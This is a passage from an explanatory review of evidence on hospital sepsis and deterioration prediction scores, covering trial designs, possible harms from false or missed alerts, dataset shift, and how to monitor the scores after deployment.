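Stanford Hospital evaluated the EDI with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below a threshold. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and doctor received an alert and were asked to meet briefly, with a checklist of possible causes. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is probably much like one whose score peaks at 66, except that only the second patient's team gets the alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the likely reason.

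*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers 9,938 patients on four medical units, about 950 of whom had a peak score within seven points of the alert threshold of 65. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1) in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The same analysis found no significant jump in this share at the threshold among patients whose scores the hospital calculated without sending alerts, which supports the result. However, the confidence interval included zero when the researchers widened the comparison to patients more than nine points from the threshold.

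It is also uncertain whether these patients deteriorated less. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may see no need to call the rapid response team, so calls can fall even if the patient is no better. The death rate changed by −0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to 5.6, which is too wide to show either benefit or harm. The estimate applies only to patients with scores near 65 and is weak evidence about those whose scores reach 85.

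Nahass and colleagues (2026) report fewer deaths in a much larger study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, where an EDI of 60 triggered an automatic notification to the rapid response team. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, the share of these patients' hospital stays that included a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Nahass and colleagues also report death rates for patients whose scores stayed just below the threshold and so triggered no notification. The crude odds ratios below are calculated from the death rates.

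| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 60 | 23.1% | 18.6% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Score just below 60 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Death rates fell by about a fifth in both groups. If the lower-risk group shows what would have happened without the notifications, the death rate in the high-risk group would have fallen from 23.1% to about 18.3%, slightly below the 18.6% that the hospitals recorded. The crude figures therefore show no benefit from the alert.

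The benefit appears only after adjustment for differences between patients in the earlier and later periods. The adjustment explains nearly all of the fall in the lower group, as it would if those patients had been much healthier in the later period, but only about a quarter of the fall in the high-risk group. This may be correct, since patients scoring just below 60 might, for example, have been younger in the later period while the ages of those scoring above 60 stayed the same.

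But the adjustment may also work less well for very ill patients, whose survival depends on details that the record captures poorly. If so, it removed too little of the background improvement from the high-risk group, and the estimated 18% reduction in the odds of death is too large. Comparing the patients' characteristics before and after, separately for each group, would help distinguish these explanations. So would testing directly whether the two adjusted ratios differ.

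Team calls rose by 12.2 per 100 high-risk stays, and the adjusted ratio implies about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100. If the extra calls were responsible, about one in four would have had to save a life. Some calls may instead have led to comfort care and discharge to hospice, which lowers deaths in the hospital without lengthening anyone's life.

The hospitals were changing in other ways too. Becker's Hospital Review reported a 15% fall in inpatient mortality six months into the rollout, while the health system was still installing Epic's electronic health record in some of its hospitals.

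### Score, response team or attention?

RWJBarnabas Health introduced the EDI notifications with staff training, a pilot and continuous monitoring. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". If so, a hospital that adopts the same score without the training, pilot and monitoring can't assume it will get the same result.

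The response team can't be the whole explanation for the positive studies. CONCERN didn't change the procedures for calling a team, SCREEN sent its alerts to the ward's own staff, and at Barnes-Jewish, sending alerts to the team made no measurable difference. The evidence on such teams is also mixed. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* reports that deaths fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges after a hospital set up a team, but it is another before-and-after study. A later research summary, EE+ POEM Archive's *Rapid response teams decrease non-ICU arrest, no effect on hospital mortality* (2025), reports fewer cardiac arrests on the wards but no effect on hospital-wide deaths.

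Differences in accuracy don't explain why only some studies found a benefit either. SCREEN reported fewer deaths with qSOFA, while the 2013 trial found no benefit from an alert that identified patients with nearly nine times the usual risk of death.

Extra attention to sepsis is harder to rule out as a cause of better outcomes, because almost every project brought some. The San Diego project spent six months preparing nurses, with surveys, teaching sessions and repeated changes to the alert. Staff recently trained on sepsis may look for it more carefully in every patient, including those the software never flags. A randomized trial doesn't remove this effect if only the wards with the alert receive the training. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to give both groups the same training and response procedures but show the alerts to only one.

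The people who ran the projects also did most of the evaluations. The developers of CONCERN, TREWS and COMPOSER each studied their own system, and the EDI studies come from hospitals that had invested in making it work. The results may still be right, but these sites were unusually motivated. A hospital that installs a score with one training session and assigns no one to follow up may not see the same benefit, even if it gets the same alerts.

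## What harm can the scores cause, and how much has been shown?

The best evidence that sepsis alerts can harm patients comes from SCREEN, the same Saudi trial that reported fewer deaths. Most other claims of harm are inferred from a score's error rate or rest on argument alone. Harm is also hard to detect because staff act on the alerts, which changes the records a hospital would use to look for it.

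### Unneeded treatment after false alerts

In SCREEN, patients with a visible alert were 2.17 times as likely as those with a hidden one to have intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours, and 1.3 times as likely to have a lactate test, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, also increased. Critical Care Reviews lists further outcomes, including "code blue" calls, which summon a resuscitation team.

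| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| Code blue call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New multidrug-resistant organisms | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

The adjusted ratios imply about seven more patients per 1,000 starting kidney replacement therapy and one or two more code blue calls. Extra fluids may have harmed some of these patients. But a patient who survives sepsis may live long enough to need dialysis, and staff who have seen an alert may call the resuscitation team sooner. The counts cover everyone on the wards, so they don't show whether the extra cases followed false alerts.

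The evidence on whether the alerts led to much more antibiotic use is mixed. Such an increase should have made both *C. difficile* and resistant organisms more common, but resistant organisms became slightly less common. *C. difficile* is still a serious complication. *Incidence of Clostridium difficile Infection After Sepsis Protocol Antibiotics* cites death rates of 8% to 37% among hospital patients with it, although some would have died of other illnesses.

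Studies of sepsis treatment protocols, which speed up antibiotics with or without a risk score, are also inconclusive about harm. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a systematic review, found only three papers that reported adverse outcomes. One found no change in resistant infections or *C. difficile*. Another found that the odds of an emergency patient receiving antibiotics rose by 8%, with no increase in antibiotic-related harm. In the third, the rate of multidrug-resistant organisms rose from 0.35% to 0.72% after a campaign for earlier antibiotics.

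Unneeded antibiotics are common even without a prediction model. *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics* (Bae, Smith and Monogue, 2022) reviewed 218 emergency patients who had at least two SIRS signs and received these drugs for suspected sepsis. About 36% had no bacterial infection, and only 19% had a confirmed one. The study didn't test an alert, so it doesn't show how much a score would add to unneeded antibiotic use.

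For Epic's models, harm from unneeded treatment is inferred from the models' accuracy. At Michigan, ESM v2 falsely flagged 163 of every 1,000 stays. If doctors gave one unneeded course of antibiotics for every 20 false flags, an invented rate, they would give about eight unneeded courses per 1,000 stays. The earlier rough estimate was one death avoided per 11,000 stays, so patients would receive about 90 unneeded courses for each death avoided. To measure the real rate, a hospital would have to compare antibiotic use in falsely flagged patients with use in similar patients whose alerts it had hidden.

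### Attention taken from other patients

A nurse who answers a false alert has less time for other patients. Researchers have counted alerts, but the studies described here didn't measure how the lost time affected those patients, so this harm has been argued for but not demonstrated.

Responding to alerts could take up substantial staff time. Wong and colleagues counted ESM v1 alerts at 24 hospitals. If each alert took ten minutes, staff at an average hospital would have spent under seven hours a day on them before the pandemic and more than nine hours a day three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, when they had little time to spare. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

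The SCREEN trial gives some indirect reassurance. It counted deaths among all patients on the wards, about 85% of whom never had an alert, so its mortality result includes any deaths caused by neglect of patients without alerts. However, the trial can't separate those deaths from the deaths that alerts prevented.

### False reassurance and unequal sensitivity

A low score may make staff worry less about a patient who has sepsis. The New York researchers who tested Epic's pediatric model warn that relying on an insensitive alert to satisfy screening mandates "may provide a false sense of security" and delay evaluation, TechTarget reports. They measured how many cases the model missed, but not whether relying on it delayed evaluation. Epic replied that the incentive program the researchers mention accepts any sepsis detection tool. This answers the claim that the program favors Epic, but it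 also means a hospital could qualify with a tool that misses most cases.

The harm from a missed alert depends on whether the score replaces screening by nurses. If nurses still screen every patient, a missed alert leaves the patient no worse off than before the score was introduced. If the hospital replaces that screening with the score, some patients whom a nurse would have caught will wait longer for treatment. A hospital could check for this delay by comparing the time to antibiotics before and after it introduces the score, in septic patients who never triggered an alert.

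False reassurance could also cause a score that is less accurate for one group to harm that group while helping another. Suppose staff without a score recognize 60 of every 100 septic patients in time. A score then flags 36 of every 100 septic patients in one group and 22 in another, and staff respond to every flag. If staff stay as vigilant as before and recognize 60% of the unflagged patients, the totals rise to about 74 and 69, so both groups benefit. If they become less vigilant and recognize only 45% of the unflagged patients, the totals are about 65 and 57, so the first group still does better than without the score, but the second does worse.

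The 36% and 22% are the pediatric model's sensitivities for all children and for Black children, but the rest of the example is invented. Researchers have measured a difference in accuracy, based on few cases, and any injury to the less well-served group is inferred from that difference.

Wong and colleagues found no such gap in ESM v2, but they counted only treated cases as sepsis. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the audit can't show whether the model missed those patients too.

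### When patients or practice change

A model can also become less accurate after a hospital has tested it. The University of Michigan paused its ESM v1 alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as an extreme case of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients now had fevers caused by COVID-19, but the model's weights still came from patients treated before the pandemic.

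The letter calls the Michigan alerts spurious, which may be too strong. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. The case is good evidence that a model can become unusable within weeks, but neither paper reports whether the extra alerts, or the loss of alerts after the pause, harmed anyone.

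Nurses noticed the problem because alerts rose sharply, but slower changes are easier to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and falsely flagged seven more patients than it would have in the earlier period. A nurse would be unlikely to notice one extra missed case, but about 100 more cases would be missed over 10,000 admissions.

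Finlayson and colleagues list many ordinary causes of such changes. A software update can alter how the record defines a variable, a merger can bring in different patients, and new standard orders can change when tests appear. They recommend that hospitals appoint a committee to monitor each model and give staff an easy way to report problems. Monitoring seems to be rare even among regulated products. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

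### How a working score distorts its own data

Monitoring a score in use is difficult because, when an alert works, clinicians prevent the event that the score predicted. Suppose a deterioration score flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 100 would deteriorate if nobody responded. Another 10 of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorate. The table shows what the hospital would measure as its response to alerts improves and the score stays the same.

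| | No response | Staff prevent 10 events | Staff prevent 15 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Measured PPV | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Measured sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The number of patients who deteriorate halves, from 30 to 15, but a hospital that looked only at the last two rows might think the score was failing and switch it off.

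Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect using a published model based on health records. They simulated treatment for some of the patients the model flagged, and changed some of those patients' outcomes from bad to good. The measured AUROC dropped substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions stayed the same.

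Refitting the model could make matters worse. In the example, a model refitted after staff had prevented 10 events would estimate a 10% risk for patients like the 100 flagged ones, instead of 20%. Such patients could then score below the threshold and lose the protection of the alert. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites a warning by Lenert and colleagues that models can become hazardous in this way if nobody monitors them. It proposes checking predictions continuously as outcomes arrive, but those outcomes would have the same distortion.

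Sepsis alerts can also bias the measured positive predictive value (PPV) upward, because an alert can prompt the orders that complete the Sepsis-3 criteria. A change in the measured PPV may therefore reflect a change in the model, in treatment or in the number of tests that doctors order.

Ansari and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- **Hide the scores of randomly chosen patients.** This gives undistorted results, but it becomes ethically difficult once staff rely on the score. The four health systems that tested ESM v2 faced this problem. Wong and colleagues write that running both Epic models silently wasn't feasible, because the hospitals depended on them for care.
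- **Track patients' outcomes instead of accuracy.** Outcomes matter more to patients, but they may stay the same because clinicians ignore an accurate score, or improve because of the season.
- **Give the model the treatment as an input.** A prediction model usually learns that treated patients are at higher risk, since doctors treat the sickest, so this can widen the gap between the prediction and the outcome. ESM v1 had a related problem with antibiotics.
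- **Use a statistical alarm that detects a change in accuracy.** Feng and colleagues developed such methods, but these don't estimate how large the change is, and simulations suggest that one of them works less well as clinicians trust the model more.

Their own proposal is to estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add them back:

true PPV = measured PPV + events prevented / patients flagged

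In the middle column of the table, this gives 10% + 10/100, or 20%. The hospital can't count prevented events, so it must estimate them from the number of extra patients treated and the effect of treatment. If the alerts led to treatment for 40 more patients, and treatment lowered their risk by an average of 25 percentage points, the alerts prevented 10 events. If treatment lowered their risk by only 10 points, the alerts prevented 4 events, and the corrected PPV is 14%.

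The correction worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew the true answer. In a hospital, it requires a reliable estimate of how much treatment helps, which is one of the main uncertainties about sepsis alerts. The method handles only one prediction per patient, whereas the median stay at Michigan produced 93 scores. It also assumes that the model influences clinicians only through alerts, which isn't true where staff can see every patient's score on a list.

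Under the same assumption, the alerts don't affect the event rate among unflagged patients, which stays at 10 in 900 throughout the table. A hospital could monitor this rate without correction. An increase would suggest that the score was missing more patients or that the unflagged patients had become sicker.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

None of the studies described here traces an individual patient's injury to a sepsis or deterioration score. In the closest case, a nurse told Butler and colleagues about patients who died of heart failure while staff treated them for sepsis, but she didn't blame a score.

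We can learn little from this about how often such injuries happen. Suppose a patient's score stays at 12 overnight, a doctor diagnoses sepsis in the morning, and the patient dies. The record shows late antibiotics, as it would in any case of missed sepsis. Nobody is likely to look into the score, because it didn't trigger an alert. To connect the death to the score, a reviewer would have to retrieve the stored scores and establish that staff had checked the patient less often because the score was low. A harmful false alert is just as hard to recognize if the chart shows only that a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics.

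In the law review article *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price argues that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Even a specific injury obviously linked to the software isn't always reported to the FDA. Routine reporting generally doesn't cover worse performance in one group of patients or a poor fit with a hospital's workflow. A health system that does notice a problem has no obvious way to tell others.

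The history of ESM v1 supports this argument. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before independent researchers showed that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that clinicians encounter alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge how a model performs across a population. If an error rate that high could go unrecognized in daily use, a small number of injuries could too.

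Incident reports and lawsuits would not establish how often the scores cause harm. A well-documented case can show that a score contributed to one patient's injury, but estimating a rate requires knowing how many patients were exposed and how many similar injuries occurred without the software. Hospitals could collect better evidence by recording, in every review of late-recognized sepsis, what the score was, whether an alert fired, who saw it and what they did.

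### Compared with care without a score

Defenders of the scores can argue that a missed case isn't necessarily a harm caused by the score, since clinicians also miss sepsis without software, and for missed alerts this is largely right. Of the 41 septic stays per 1,000 at Michigan, ESM v2 failed to flag 16 in advance, but without the model, staff would have had no alert for any of the 41. The patients in those 16 stays are worse off only if the score made someone less vigilant or replaced a better check.

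The reply is weaker for false alerts, which add work and sometimes treatment that wouldn't otherwise have occurred. Even then, the comparison depends on what the hospital did before. A hospital that replaces SIRS alerts with a more selective model may reduce unneeded treatment, while one that adopts a model after having no automated alerts will probably increase it.

A randomized trial can make this comparison directly by counting benefits and harms in patients with and without alerts. SCREEN did so, but its mortality result depends on statistical adjustment. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* notes that the raw death rates were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. The 15% reduction in risk appeared only after adjustment, though some adjustment is necessary in a stepped-wedge trial. Kidney replacement therapy and code blue calls were more common with visible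 alerts both before and after adjustment. These were secondary outcomes, so they are less certain than a planned main result. Even so, the adjusted increases should be counted as possible harms if the adjusted fall in deaths is cited as a benefit.
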